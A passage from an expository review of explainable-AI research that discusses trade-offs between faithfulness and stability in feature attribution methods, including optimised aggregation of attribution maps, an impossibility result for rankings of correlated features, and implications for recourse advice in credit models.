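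Spatial smoothness is also different from stability. A method that returned the same checkerboard for every image would be perfectly stable but very grainy. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the two properties are indirectly linked, because in images, where neighbouring pixels are similar, a network whose output changes sharply with its input also produces grainy gradient maps.

The middle column of the table follows from this argument. They trained a network with a smoothed ReLU, which bends gradually at zero instead of having a sharp corner. Its plain gradient (0.202) is smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ordinary network (0.286) and has no gap. They conclude that a developer can get smoother explanations without compromising faithfulness. But any network's gradient has zero gap by definition, and the smoother map explains a different network. Someone who has to explain the ordinary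 ReLU network must still choose between a smoother map and a more faithful one.

### Combining attributions

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) leave the model unchanged and average several methods' attribution maps, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each image, they choose the weights that minimise infidelity, average sensitivity (their stability score), or the sum of the two.

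Averaging helps because both scores are squared errors. Suppose one map predicts that the output will fall by 4, another predicts a fall of 8, and the actual fall is 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average of the two maps predicts a fall of 6, so its squared error is 1. Decker and colleagues prove that a combined map's error is never higher than the weighted average of the individual maps' errors, and that the gain equals the variance of their predictions, which is 4 here. The combined map can still have a higher error than the best individual map unless the weights are well chosen.

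The experiment combined seven gradient-based methods on a ResNet18, using a blur to choose each method's weight. The infidelity column, however, shows scores from replacing pixels with zeros. The ROAD column shows scores from removing the most important 10 percent of pixels. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Combination optimised for | Average sensitivity | Infidelity | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
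| Stability | 0.410 | 2.97 | −3.36 |
| Both | 0.427 | 2.83 | −3.30 |
| Infidelity | 0.471 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
| Best single method on each score | 0.483 | 3.14 | −3.09 |

Infidelity and sensitivity trade off across the first three rows. Two objectives that favour different weights always conflict to some extent, so only the size of the conflict is informative. With a different set of seven methods, and with the blur also used for scoring, optimising for stability instead of infidelity raised infidelity by 14 percent, from 2.595 to 2.956.

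However, the combination optimised for stability is the most faithful of the three when measured by ROAD. One possible reason is that it relies on guided backpropagation, which is both the most stable of the seven single methods and the best by ROAD.

Optimising for both properties beat each individual method on all three scores in the table, though it requires running seven methods instead of one. As with POE, the trade-off among the best possible attributions did not prevent improvements over existing ones.

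The figures may somewhat overstate stability, because the objective compares an image with its neighbours using the same weights for all of them. In practice, each neighbour would get its own weights. Decker and colleagues found that the best weights varied widely between images, though they probably vary less between near-identical ones.

### One meaning of faithfulness at a time

One objection is that each result applies to only one definition of faithfulness. For example, the gradient of $x^2$ is continuous and scores perfectly on gradient matching, but it fails recourse sensitivity at $x=0$. The theorem of Fokkema and colleagues is therefore no evidence that a continuous attribution must depart from the gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the more general point that attributions have meaning only relative to their mathematical assumptions, so asking which of two explanations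 is correct often amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

The meaning of stability can also shift. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here a stable ranking stays the same each time the model is retrained, and a complete ranking has no ties. In the paper's example, a lender retrains a credit model with different random seeds. About half of the resulting models rely more on income and half more on the ratio of debt to income, so no single ranking can match them all.

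Their recommended solution is to average attributions over many retrained models and report a tie. But they define a ranking as faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model does. Under that definition, a tie is unfaithful to every model that ranks one feature above the other, so stability and faithfulness conflict even without requiring completeness. Ties solve the problem only under a weaker definition, where a faithful ranking must never contradict the model but may leave a pair undecided. This argument does not address whether one model's explanation changes between similar inputs.

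A conflict that follows from a stated definition is still a real conflict for anyone who needs explanations that meet that definition. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs every listed change to work, while the scientist can discard false leads and worries more about missing true ones. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people auditing a model did better with faithful explanations, and people answering what-if questions did better with stable ones. If the purpose determines which claim to test, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, it also determines which of these proofs matters.

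A lender that promises applicants useful advice therefore can't dismiss the recourse theorem on the grounds that gradient matching leads to a different result. The theorem doesn't apply if the lender's model approves a convex set of applications. But if the model has two approval zones and some applicants can reach both, more data or better smoothing won't remove the conflict. The lender then has to let the advice change abruptly between similar applicants, show applicants more than one option, or accept that someone will receive an explanation that doesn't direct them toward approval.
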